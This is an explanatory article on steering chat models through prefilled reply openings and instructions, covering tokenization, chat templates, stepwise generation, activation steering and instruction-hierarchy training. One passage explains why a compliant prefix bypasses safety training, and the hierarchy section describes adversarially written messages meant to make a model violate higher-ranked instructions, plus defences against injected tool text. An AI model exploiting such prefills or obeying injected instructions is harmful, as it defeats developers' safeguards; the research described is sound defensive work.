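# Steering a language model with a fixed opening or with instructions in its context

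## How a chat model reads its context and continues it

A large language model is a program that produces text by extending the text it already has. Without retraining the model, people can steer its output by changing its context, which is all the text it has when it produces the next piece of output. One method is to write the first words of the model's reply, called a prefix, and let the model continue from them. The other is to put an instruction, a request for some property of the output, in the text the model processes before it replies. Developers use both methods to set a format, a tone or a line of argument, and in longer tasks they can apply them again at each stage of the writing.

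### Tokens and next-token probabilities

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. The model operates on these tokens, not directly on words or letters. OpenAI estimates in its help pages that an English token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word.

Most tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, which merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol and repeats. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, illustrate it with the string abcababc. The most common pair is ab, and replacing it with d gives dcddc. The most common pair is then dc, and replacing it with e gives ede. This shortens the string from eight symbols to three and adds two entries to the vocabulary. Applied to English, the procedure expands a starting set of around a hundred characters into tens of thousands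 of tokens, and most common words end up as a single token. Spaces and capitals matter, so "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front may be three different tokens.

Given a context, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, namely the probability that this token comes next. Let x stand for the context at the start and y for a reply made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ. The probability of the whole reply is then a product, as Woo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefillShare*, write it in more compact notation:

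p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If the three tokens of a reply have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the reply has a probability of 0.09. Each factor depends on x and on every reply token before it, so a change in x can change all of them. The formula is the same whether the model generated the earlier tokens or somebody typed them in.

A chat model generates text from left to right. As the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes, the software picks a token, appends it to the context, and computes the probabilities again. It can pick the most likely token every time, or draw one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how far these random draws stray from the most likely tokens. Because random draws can produce many different replies to the same context, researchers measure a steering method's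 reliability over many outputs. Ordinary generation never revises an earlier token. Diffusion language models, which Baptista and colleagues treat as an emerging alternative, work on an entire stretch of text at once.

### From a list of messages to one string

A chat model processes a conversation as a single sequence of tokens, even though the interface displays separate messages. In Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the company's software library for running models, the input is a list of messages, each with a role and content. The system role holds directives on how the model should act, the user role holds the person's messages, and the assistant role holds the model's messages. A chat template, a formatting rule that comes with the model, joins the messages into one string with markers that show where each turn begins or ends. Developers fine-tune chat models on conversations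 in this form, and that training gives the markers their effect.

The role markers differ a good deal between models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were fine-tuned from the same base model, but Mistral's template brackets the user's messages, while Zephyr's gives each role its own opening token. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) lists the templates of five models, and the one for DeepSeek-7B-Chat uses the words "User" and "Assistant" with colons. Developers using Anthropic's older text-completion interface similarly typed the labels "Human" and "Assistant" into one long string, with the system prompt in front. Hugging Face warns that a model can perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. Experiments that vary roles across models therefore have to document the markers precisely, and *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) records the exact pair for every model it covers.

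A system prompt consists of instructions placed before the conversation, usually by the developer, and models learn in training to give it priority over what users write. The name of its role can vary between formats. In the Harmony format, which OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models, the "developer" message holds the system prompt, while the "system" message mostly holds settings such as the date and reasoning effort.

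The model starts generating where the string ends. For an ordinary reply, the software ends the string with the marker that opens an assistant turn. The model then produces the reply token by token, and the software stops when the model generates an end-of-turn marker. Without the opening marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

A developer can also write some text, called a prefill, after the opening marker and leave the turn unfinished. Hugging Face's library has a setting for this, and so does vLLM's model server, according to *OpenAI-Compatible Server*. In both, this setting can't be combined with the one that starts a new assistant turn, because the string must end with either a new turn or an unfinished one. vLLM can also return the complete string so that a developer can inspect exactly what went into the model. Support varies among commercial services.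 Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended the technique with an example for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026).

A reasoning model's turn starts with a block of reasoning, followed by the answer, so a developer who uses a prefill has to choose which of the two to open. In Hugging Face's library, prefilling the answer closes the reasoning block before generation starts, while prefilling the reasoning leaves the block open for the model to continue. The chat template in *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) switches reasoning off by putting the marker that closes the block directly after the marker that opens it. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language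 Models* (2026) instead prefills an opening reasoning tag for three sets of arithmetic problems, and uses no prefill for three sets of coding problems. Its models are diffusion models, so prefilling is not limited to models that generate text from left to right.

### One request in three layouts

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) uses the task of arguing for a ban on single-use plastics to demonstrate a system that makes a steering choice at every step of a longer text. The table shows where each kind of steering goes in a simplified version of the paper's long prompts. Each row is one string, read from left to right, with the template's markers between the cells.

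| Layout | System text | User text | Assistant text before generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | You are a helpful assistant. | Write an argument for banning single-use plastics. | None |
| With an instruction | You are a helpful assistant. Support the argument with a concrete example. | Write an argument for banning single-use plastics. | None |
| With a prefix | You are a helpful assistant. | Write an argument for banning single-use plastics. | For example |

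In the unsteered layout, the reply might open, for example, with marine pollution, a definition or a concession to the other side. The instruction adds a sentence to x, so it affects every factor of the product, but it fixes no word of the reply. The model could put the example at the start or the end, or leave it out. The prefix leaves the unsteered string unchanged up to the start of the assistant turn, then adds two words that the model has to continue. In Bamberger and colleagues' illustration, the sentence goes on to California's ban on single-use plastics.

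Before "For example", their own prefill has a heading for internal reasoning, a first-person planning note about the need to look at case studies, and a heading for the claim. The note is an instruction because it specifies a kind of content without fixing the wording of the claim, even though it sits in the assistant turn as if the model had written it. Such a note is called guidance, and a prefill can contain guidance, a prefix or both.

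The end of the supplied text always forces a token boundary, so no token can span the supplied and generated text, as *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) explains. This causes problems when the tokenizer would have split the combined text differently. For instance, if someone types a space after "For example", the space falls before the boundary, though it would normally be part of the next word's token. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) finds that larger models are often equally or more sensitive to unexpected boundaries. One remedy, token healing, removes the last supplied token and has the model regenerate it, requiring the result to match the removed text. A more exact remedy, ByteSampler, accounts for every valid token sequence that covers the supplied text.

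### Stopping and resuming

A model can generate a long output in separate pieces, called steps. A program can set a stop marker, a string at which the server halts generation, and can add text to the context before requesting the next step.

Bamberger and colleagues instruct the generator, the model that writes the text, to put every claim between an opening and a closing tag. In the plastics task, the program first writes the beginning of a step into the assistant turn. The model continues until it produces the closing tag, and the server stops. The program keeps the finished claim where it is, adds the beginning of the next step (in one of their illustrations, a note about case studies from Rwanda) and has the model resume. In symbols, the model draws the text of step i from

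p(zᵢ | x, z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁, aᵢ)

where x is the original request with its system prompt, z₁ to zᵢ₋₁ are the earlier steps and aᵢ is the text supplied for the current one. Earlier steps stay in the context, so a choice at step 1 can still influence step 3. When the claims are complete, the model generates the finished argument as a last piece, with all of them in view.

Models that use tools also stop and resume. In OpenAI's Harmony format, the model generates a marker that signals a function call, and the software stops generation. The software then runs the function, appends the result as a message with its own role, opens a new assistant turn and lets the model continue. In OpenAI's example, the result is a weather report for San Francisco. The model didn't generate the report, but everything it generates afterwards depends on it.

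Instructions can also change between turns. Anthropic's release notes describe a system message that a developer inserts mid-conversation and that applies only to the current turn. But Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* sets out a rule against editing the messages, tools or system prompt around a block of the model's reasoning during a conversation. The rule covers all accounts that use Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 through the API, though Anthropic still supports some adjustments.

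### Other meanings of "prefill" and "prefix"

Both words have several uses in the literature, and only one concerns the wording of a reply. Even for that use, terms vary. Anthropic uses the term "prefilling", while *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, from LiteLLM, describes a "prefix" setting. LiteLLM is a library that connects programs to many model services. In its example, a question about the 2022 World Cup is followed by the supplied opening "Argentina". The service returns only the continuation, " won the FIFA World Cup in 2022.", so the developer's program has to join the two parts.

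Engineers who run models on servers use "prefill" for the phase in which the server processes the whole prompt at once, before the decode phase generates one token at a time (*An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving*, 2026). During prefill, the server computes and stores numerical vectors for each prompt token. Attention uses these vectors to let a token's representation draw on other tokens. In models of this kind, each token draws only on earlier ones (*From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, 2026). Every request goes through prefill, whether or not anyone has written an opening for the reply. If someone has, the server processes that opening along with the rest of the prompt.

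In prefix caching, the server reuses the stored vectors for any beginning that a new prompt shares with an earlier one, such as a long system prompt. This can save computation in stepwise generation. In the system that Woo and colleagues built, the server appends each model's output to the shared context and processes only the new tokens before the next model starts generating.

Prefix tuning, introduced by Li and Liang (2021) in *Prefix-Tuning*, leaves all of a model's parameters unchanged and trains a small set of numerical vectors for each task. The model attends to these vectors as if they were "virtual tokens", but they are learned rather than written and need not correspond to any words. By training 0.1% as many parameters as the full model has, Li and Liang matched ordinary fine-tuning when data was plentiful and beat it when data was scarce, on models of that time such as GPT-2. The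 method has done poorly on modern large models. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) attributes this to the placement of the vectors inside the attention mechanism and proposes moving their effect outside it. The word "prefix" still causes confusion, since *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?* (2026) discusses prefix tuning alongside a method that fine-tunes a model on the first few tokens of its written responses.

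### Control and attribution

OpenAI notes that a format description in the prompt influences a gpt-oss model's output but does not guarantee that the output will follow the format. A prefix guarantees its own words, but the model still chooses the rest of the sentence. The usual measure of control is adherence, the share of outputs that show the requested property. Controllability is a broader term for how reliably a steering input produces the intended property, in a single step or in the finished text.

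If an argument about plastics turns out persuasive after several steered steps, outcome attribution means working out which steering choice made it persuasive. Authorship concerns which words the model generated and which, like "For example", it received.

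## The prefix: supplying the opening words

The prefix, the supplied opening words of an output, can begin a whole reply or a single step of a longer text. Its words appear with certainty, and the model generates everything after them. If x is the context, f the prefix and z the continuation, the model draws z from

p(z | x, f)

It makes no difference to these probabilities that the developer wrote f.

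### Selecting from the replies a model could already give

Adding a prefix leaves the model unchanged and selects from its possible replies. The product rule splits the probability of any reply into a factor for its opening and a factor for the rest:

p(f, z | x) = p(f | x) × p(z | x, f)

Suppose a developer uses no prefix, samples a large number of ordinary replies, and throws away every reply that does not begin with f. Among the replies that remain, the share with the continuation z is

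p(f, z | x) / p(f | x) = p(z | x, f)

Another way to get texts with a chosen opening is to generate many texts and discard those that don't begin with it, which statisticians call rejection sampling. Under plain sampling, where the software draws every token from the model's own probabilities, this produces exactly the same distribution of texts as a prefix but takes far more computation.

Suppose 2% of unsteered replies to the request about single-use plastics open with "For example". A developer would then need an average of 1 / 0.02 = 50 samples to get one usable reply. However, 50 samples would contain no usable reply about 36% of the time, and a 95% chance of getting at least one would take 149 samples. With the prefix, every sample opens with "For example", so twenty such arguments would take 20 samples instead of about 1,000.

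Real openings can be far rarer than that. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, measured how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct begins its answers to the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. The most likely first token had an average probability of 0.653, and the twentieth most likely had 0.000013. At that probability, a developer would need roughly 77,000 samples for each reply that began with the twentieth choice. When Kim and No forced that choice, the model still solved 85.41% of the problems, against 87.69% with the top choice. The rare openings that worked included "Convert" and "Initially".

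Raising the temperature is a poor way to reach rare openings. At a temperature of 2.0, the twentieth choice rose to a probability of about 0.0018, so it had a 1.4% chance of appearing at least once in eight samples. The higher temperature also makes every later choice more random, including the delicate steps in the middle of a calculation. A prefix guarantees the rare opening without changing the settings for the rest of the reply.

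The same reasoning helps explain why supplying the first few words of a compliant reply is enough to bypass safety training, a finding cited in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026). If a model's refusals depend heavily on how the reply opens, a compliant prefix selects the rare replies in which the model did not refuse.

### Where the match with rejection sampling fails

The equation holds for sequences of tokens, but developers supply text, and the same text can correspond to more than one token sequence. Rejection sampling on text would keep replies in which a single token runs across the end of the prefix, but supplying the prefix rules them out because it forces a token boundary there. *Are you going to finish that?* demonstrates the effect with the prompt "natural language processin", after which a small Llama 3.2 model gave "g" a probability of only 0.002. In the model's training data,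 "processing" was a single token, so seeing "processin" split into pieces was evidence of a different word.

*From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) gives a precise test of whether the way a prompt is split into tokens affects the continuation. The prompt is "In the kingdom of the blind, the", and two possible continuations are " one" and " ills", each starting with a space. Moving the space from the continuations to the end of the prompt should not change how likely "one" is relative to "ills". If it does, the software has conditioned on one tokenization of the prompt instead of considering every token sequence that matches the text.

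In English, ending the prefix on a complete word with no trailing space avoids the problem, but the problem is harder to avoid in code. *Are you going to finish that?* examined seven tokenizers on six programming languages. For all but one tokenizer, at least half of the boundaries after punctuation marks fell inside a longer token. An opening brace for JSON, a data format full of punctuation, can cause the same problem if the tokenizer has a single token for a brace and the quotation mark after it.

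Sampling settings can also break the match if they make the opening impossible. Software that always picks the most likely token produces the same reply every time, so if that reply doesn't start with "For example", resampling will never produce one that does. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens at each position, up to a total probability such as 95%, so it can exclude a rare opening. A prefix still works under these settings, but the resulting text is one the model could not have produced unaided. Changing the temperature doesn't break the match as long as both procedures use the same value, though it changes how many samples rejection sampling needs.

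Reasoning models complicate this further because their replies depend on the reasoning before them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of a model's reasoning blocks lead to a case study and half to a definition. After the case-study reasoning, 4% of replies open with "For example", and after the definition reasoning none do. The overall rate is still 2%, but rejection sampling keeps only replies that follow case-study reasoning. If a developer lets the model reason first and then supplies "For example", half of the replies will follow definition reasoning. If the developer's prefill skips the reasoning, the replies will follow no reasoning.

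### Why a few opening words affect the whole text

An opening such as "For example" limits how the sentence can sensibly continue, and that sentence shapes the ones after it. The model can also attend directly to the opening words when it generates later tokens.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, tested how much that direct influence matters. They studied three reasoning models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. On GSM8K, these models usually begin their reasoning with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First", and the reasoning runs much longer after "Okay" or "Alright". The difference in length remained when the researchers forced each of the four openings on every question, so it can't come only from hard questions prompting both an "Okay" and a long solution.

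They then took reasoning that began with "Okay" or "Alright", replaced that first word, kept the next 199 tokens unchanged, and let the model continue. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens the model then generated, with the share of correct answers in brackets.

| Model | First word unchanged | Replaced with "To" | Replaced with "First" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 1,461 (88.6%) | 419 (86.3%) | 525 (86.9%) |
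| Qwen, 7 billion | 1,019 (94.8%) | 483 (93.7%) | 347 (94.5%) |
| Llama, 8 billion | 1,348 (89.0%) | 683 (86.6%) | 666 (85.9%) |

Replacing one word 200 tokens back shortened the remaining reasoning by roughly half or more and lowered accuracy by at most about three percentage points. The opposite replacement made the reasoning longer. On coding problems, the same kind of edit shortened the remainder by only 5% to 13%.

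Liu and colleagues also compared the model's next-token probabilities under "First" and "Okay" at every position. A tenth of the positions accounted for about 69% to 82% of the total difference. When they blocked attention to the first word at these sensitive positions, the gap in length between the two openings shrank by 51% to 96%. So the first word affects length mostly through a small number of later token choices. The experiment covered only reasoning length, in models with a common ancestor, and other properties may depend less on the opening.

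Kim and No found a broader effect on content. They removed the first token from each math solution and measured how much the remaining texts differed in meaning. Solutions whose first token was picked at random from the twenty most likely varied more than ordinary samples, even though all later tokens were sampled in the usual way.

### Steering only the beginning: Prefix Steering

Activation steering, a related method, changes the model's activations instead of the text. Activations are the numerical vectors that the model computes for each token. To find a direction for politeness, for example, researchers average the activations for polite sentences and subtract the average for impolite ones. They then shift the model's activations in that direction as it generates text, often at every token.

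*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) tests whether steering a model only at the beginning is sufficient. Its method, Prefix Steering, starts at the last token of the prompt and stops after a fixed number of positions. The one-token version steers only at that last prompt token, from which the model computes the first token of its reply. The five-token version continues through the first four tokens of the reply.

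Zhu and Zhu had a theoretical reason to expect this to work. Attention takes a weighted average of vectors from earlier tokens. Suppose an existing token has a weight of 3 and an added prompt token would have a weight of 1. Giving the existing token a weight of 4 and a vector equal to the weighted average of the two has the same effect as adding the prompt token. Zhu and Zhu proved that, under certain conditions, such a change exists for a single attention component with everything else held fixed. The proof does not extend to a whole model generating freely.

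Zhu and Zhu ran their main experiments on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, expressing positive sentiment, being polite, ending a math solution with the answer in a LaTeX box, and ending it with the answer in plain text. They compared their method with full-length steering, an unsteered model, and a system prompt such as "Respond politely and respectfully." Because strong steering can damage a model's general ability, they also measured accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, or on the math problems. They used 50 examples to find the steering strength that gave the most control while preserving at least 80% of the unsteered model's accuracy.

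In Zhu and Zhu's plots of control against accuracy, one-token and five-token steering often kept much of the control of full-length steering and lost less accuracy. On the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, steering five tokens instead of one gave stronger control but generally lost more accuracy. Full-length steering still gave the strongest control in some settings. The system prompt performed well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, but steering achieved stronger control on refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box their math answers, so a prompt that asks for plain text has to counteract that tendency.

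The two formatting tasks are the best evidence that early steering can have a lasting effect. The format applies to the end of a solution of up to 4,096 tokens, long after the steering had stopped.

This evidence about text prefixes is indirect, because Prefix Steering alters activations and supplies no words. Researchers also build the steering direction from examples of the property they want, so it may carry more of that property than a few ordinary words can. The experiments also don't show how the effect lasts. In one example, steering only the last prompt token led the model to begin with "Sorry" and refuse a request for drug synthesis instructions. The altered activations may have kept influencing later tokens, or the word "Sorry" may have been the main cause of the refusal that followed. A developer would get much the same result by supplying "Sorry" as text only if the word was the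 main cause. The word replacements by Liu and colleagues are more direct evidence, since they changed only the text.

### Everyday uses

Most prefixes in practical use are short. Anthropic's guide for models that accepted prefills gives the example of extracting a product's name, size, price and color as JSON. Without a prefix, Claude wrote an introductory sentence before the JSON, then repeated the details after it and offered further help. A program that expected only JSON would fail on that reply. With an opening brace as the prefix, Claude continued straight into the data and stopped at the closing brace. The opening brace prevents an introduction but not a remark after the data, so a developer may still need a stop marker.

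A prefix can also keep a model in character. In another of the guide's examples, Claude has been playing Sherlock Holmes for fifty turns when the user shows it a muddy shoe. Without a prefix, its reply begins "As an AI assistant", but with the prefix "[Sherlock Holmes]" it answers as Holmes.

Longer prefixes can determine a reply's content as well as its form. An Anthropic code example asks Claude for its favorite color and supplies most of the answer, ending with "it would be green because". The model only has to provide the reasons, so the reply isn't evidence that it would have picked green without the prefix.

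Researchers who run multiple-choice tests use prefixes such as "The answer is" to make the model's first token more likely to be one of the options. But such a generic opening contains no information about which answer is right, and *On the Tip of the Tongue* found that it did not help with open-ended questions.

Kim and No used forced openings to train models. In the kind of reinforcement learning they studied, a model makes several attempts at the same problem and learns from the differences in their scores, so it learns little from near-identical attempts. Their method picks several first tokens at random from the model's most likely candidates and divides the attempts evenly among them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained this way averaged 43.82% accuracy on four sets of harder math problems, compared with 37.58% after the same training with ordinary sampling.

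Supplying a model's opening words is a practice older than chat assistants. In 2019, researchers at Salesforce trained a model called CTRL on texts that began with control codes, such as a label for reviews, so that users could choose a type of text by supplying its code. Kojima and colleagues (2022) then got models to write out their reasoning by starting the answer with "Let's think step by step". Bamberger and colleagues recount how developers later trained models to reason at length without the phrase. Supplied words are still useful during reasoning. Liu and colleagues describe a method that makes a model continue by appending "Wait" when it is about to stop.

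### The limits of fixed wording

A model's continuation can fail to fit the meaning of the prefix. "For example, plastic pollution is a serious problem" begins with the right phrase but contains no example. The model could also give an example that supports the other side. Such failures were rare for the openings that Bamberger and colleagues tested, but those were common phrases with strong conventional meanings. A vaguer opening, such as "In this case", constrains the continuation much less.

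Fixed wording is also narrower than the property a developer usually wants. Bamberger and colleagues use prefixes to choose a discourse relation, which is how one piece of text relates to another, such as by giving an example, a cause or a contrast. Each relation has many possible openings. An example can begin with "For instance", "Consider Kenya", or simply "Rwanda banned plastic bags in 2008". Suppose that 30% of unsteered replies open with some example and 2% open with the words "For example". The prefix "For example" then covers only one-fifteenth of the replies that open with an example.

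The replies that a fixed prefix rules out may differ in substance as well as wording from those it allows. A writer who starts with a country and a date has committed to a specific case, while "For example" can lead into a generality. A developer can recover some variety by alternating between several prefixes, but has to think of them in advance and decide how often to use each.

A suitable prefix can also be placed at the wrong point in the text. "Therefore" reads oddly as the first word of an argument, because there is nothing yet to conclude from, but it may fit well at the third step, after two claims. Even "For example" is a questionable first step, since Bamberger and colleagues cite opening an argument with an example as a choice that can lead the text in a poor direction.

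An opening that the model rarely uses can be good or bad. "Convert" was rare in Kim and No's math solutions because the model strongly favored other openings, but it worked nearly as well when they forced the model to start with it. "Therefore" would be rare at the start of an argument because it doesn't belong there. Kim and No tested only the model's twenty most likely first tokens, and results varied even within that range. In the base version of Gemma 4 31B, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, accuracy fell as the first token became less likely.

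## The instruction: asking for a property of the text

An instruction is text in the context that asks for a property of the output without fixing its words, such as "support the argument with a concrete example", "reply in French" or "stay under 200 words". An instruction changes the request, whereas a prefix selects among the replies the model could already give to the original request. If x is the original context and x′ is the context with the instruction added, the model draws the whole reply y from p(y | x′) instead of p(y | x).

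### How an instruction changes the replies

Suppose that 60% of unsteered replies to the request about single-use plastics contain an example somewhere, 30% open with one, and 2% open with the words "For example". These numbers are invented. The table compares four ways of getting arguments from the model.

| Procedure | Contains an example | Opens with an example | Opens with "For example" |
|---|---|---|---|
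| No steering | 60% | 30% | 2% |
| No steering, discarding replies without an example | 100% | 50% | 3.3% |
| Instruction to support the argument with a concrete example | 95% | 45% | 10% |
| Prefix "For example" | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The instruction does more than select among existing replies, so its results differ from those of discarding replies that lack an example. With the instruction, 5% of replies still lack one, and "For example" is three times as common as it is with discarding, because a request for an example also favors the stock phrase for introducing one. An instruction can likewise shift length, tone or vocabulary when nobody asked for that. The instruction also allows replies that the prefix rules out.

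Chat models comply with requests because developers fine-tuned them on conversations in which the assistant follows the instructions in the messages. The next-token formula doesn't itself make a model comply. A base model, which has only learned to continue text, might continue "Support the argument with a concrete example" with another line of a homework assignment.

That training also limits what an instruction can achieve. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that plays a six-year-old child but answers 1,538 degrees Celsius when asked for the melting point of iron. Wording also affects how well a model follows an instruction. They gave Qwen-2.5-7B the same constraints in five phrasings, using IFEval, a benchmark that automatically checks requirements such as length limits and output formats. Strict accuracy ranged from 56.8% to 63.8%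 depending on the phrasing.

### Where an instruction can stand

A context can hold many instructions at once, in any of four places. These places differ in how much authority the model is trained to give them and in how far they are from the text it is about to generate.

| Place | Usual writer | Trained authority | Distance from the new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Developer | Above the user | At the start of the context, so it grows with every turn |
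| User turn | User | Below the system prompt | Short for the latest message |
| Mid-conversation system message | Developer | Above the user and earlier system instructions | Short at first, then grows |
| Guidance in the assistant turn | Developer, in the model's voice | None under OpenAI's rules | Shortest, and a program can renew it at each step |

The ranking of authority is called the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks OpenAI's own fixed rules first, followed by system messages, developer messages, user messages and default guidelines. Only OpenAI writes "system" messages, and an ordinary system prompt counts as a developer message. When two instructions of equal rank contradict each other, the later one replaces the earlier one.

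Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the hierarchy with sets. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of role i, counting from the highest rank down. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any reply remains, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

If a system prompt asks for an argument that opens with "For example" and the user asks for fewer than 100 words, a reply can satisfy both, so both requests count. If the user instead asks for an opening of "Therefore", no reply can satisfy both, and the user's request no longer counts. Read literally, the formula would also drop a word limit in the same user message, because it treats everything from one role as a single set. In Guo and colleagues' explanation, only the conflicting instruction is dropped.

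Assistant and tool messages have no authority under OpenAI's rules, so a model that followed these rules strictly would not treat guidance in such messages as an instruction it had to obey. The guidance can still work, because the model tends to continue a text consistently. After a note such as "I should examine case studies", the model is likely to make a claim about a case study.

Like a prefix, guidance conditions the model's output. If g is the guidance note, the model draws the claim z from p(z | x, g). Bamberger and colleagues use guidance to choose each claim's subtopic and a prefix to choose its structure. In their results, 87.8% of the claims covered the chosen subtopic. They used an open Qwen model, which OpenAI's rules do not govern.

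The distance between an instruction and the text it should affect matters for two practical reasons. Everything added to the context after a system prompt can weaken its effect, and after fifty turns that can be a lot of text. A system prompt also applies to the whole reply, so a developer who wants a case study only in the third claim has to describe that position in words, whereas guidance is placed directly before the claim.

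### Adding a system message mid-conversation

Anthropic's API takes the system prompt in its own field, ahead of all the messages. A developer can also append messages with the system role later in the conversation. In the example from Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, a code-review assistant starts with an instruction to be concise in its system prompt. After the user's second request, the developer appends a system message with the new requirement that every suggestion include explicit type annotations.

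The new instruction applies from that point onward. It takes precedence over the user's messages, and over the original system prompt and earlier system messages where they conflict with it. A developer could instead rewrite the original system prompt, but that changes the start of the context and requires more processing. On recent Claude models, it also invalidates the reasoning blocks after the edited text. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* therefore advises developers to keep a conversation append-only and change instructions through system messages.

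The placement rules keep the message close to the reply. A system message that contains text must follow a user turn or a tool result, and it must either end the conversation or come directly before an assistant turn. For Claude models that no longer accept a prefill, this is the closest a developer can put an instruction to the start of the reply.

A developer can also set the message to expire, so that its text stays in the model's context only until the next user message. Tool results count as user messages here. Anthropic's example is a note that the reader is on call and needs a reply of under 50 words. In the plastics task, a developer could use such a message to ask for a concrete example in one argument without affecting the next. A program that runs long tasks can repeat a reminder after every batch of tool results, and the model receives only the newest copy. The program has to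 leave the expired copies unchanged in the conversation record, since deleting one would count as an edit.

Even with this authority, the wording matters because Anthropic trains Claude to resist instructions that appear to work against the user. Telling Claude what has changed is therefore more effective than telling it to "ignore what the user said". Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 may ignore a system message that directly follows a tool result, because their training against malicious instructions in tool results can make them treat the message as untrusted text. Anthropic also warns developers not to put web pages or other outside text into a system message, because that would give the text the developer's authority.

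Support for the feature has spread quickly. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation page *Mid-conversation system messages* listed only Claude Opus 4.8, but the current version lists eleven models, from Opus 4.8 to Claude Fable 5.2, including the smaller Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

### How developers train the hierarchy

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy in 2024. They trained models to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit with higher-ranked ones and to ignore those that conflict. Later work has mostly changed the training examples.

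Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning. Each task has a high-ranked instruction, such as a requirement to include the word "kiwi", a short program that checks the reply, and an empty slot for a lower-ranked message. A second model fills the slot with a message meant to make GPT-5-Mini violate the instruction, tests the message on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revises it. GPT-5-Mini then produces several replies, and the training rewards those that pass. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and a reply that refuses them fails, to keep the model from learning to refuse everything suspicious.

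Across 16 tests, the share of replies that followed the higher-ranked instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. In a separate test of conflicts between system and user messages, it rose from 84% to 95%. For conflicts between system and developer messages, it stayed at 86%. Scores on science and math questions barely changed, but the win rate of ordinary chat replies against those of an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

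*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) uses a simpler method for the same goal. Programs write a complete reply to each of two conflicting instructions, so that one reply can serve as the preferred answer and the other as the rejected one. Swapping the system and user roles gives a second training example. A model can't do well on both examples by favoring the content of one instruction, so it has to use the role, or the position that goes with it.

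Training does not guarantee compliance. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the published rules as partly a target. Training can lag behind them, and a model may give the right replies in training for reasons that fail in new situations.

### When the system prompt and the user disagree

When the system prompt and the user's message conflict, open models from 2024 often follow the user's message. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, tested two Llama 3.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B by putting one constraint in the system prompt and an incompatible one in the user's message. The models followed the system prompt in 4% to 18% of cases. Adding "You must always follow this constraint." to the system prompt raised the rate to between 25% and 32% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but it stayed below 19% for the two smaller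 models.

In a typical failure, the model's attention concentrated on the user's instruction, especially in the later layers. Zeng and colleagues' remedy, V-Steer, finds the attention components in which the user's instruction contributes more than the system prompt's to the first token of the reply. In those components, it scales up the vectors that the server stores for each token of the system prompt's instruction and scales down those for the user's. Compliance with the system prompt rose to between 70% and 92%. The method requires a person or a rule to mark the two conflicting stretches of text.

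Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, studied such conflicts in eight models. They wrote 41 pairs of mutually exclusive constraints, such as English against Spanish or bullet points against paragraphs, with a program to check each one. They tested every pair in four conditions:

- one constraint in the system prompt and only a task in the user's message
- one constraint in the user's message and no system prompt
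- opposing constraints in the system prompt and the user's message
- both constraints in a single user message

They ran each pair in both directions on 50 tasks. In the conflict condition they also combined five styles of system prompt with five styles of user message, for a total of 114,800 prompts per model.

Every model followed a single constraint at least 94% of the time, so the constraints were easy on their own. When two constraints conflicted, compliance with the one in the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96% across models. To separate the effect of the system role from the effect of coming first, the researchers subtracted from this rate the rate at which each model followed the first constraint when both were in the user's message. A positive difference means that the system role gives an instruction extra weight. The table shows this difference and the share of replies that mentioned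 the contradiction.

| Model | Effect of the system role | Replies that mention the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 | 4.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 | 34.3% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 | 5.9% |

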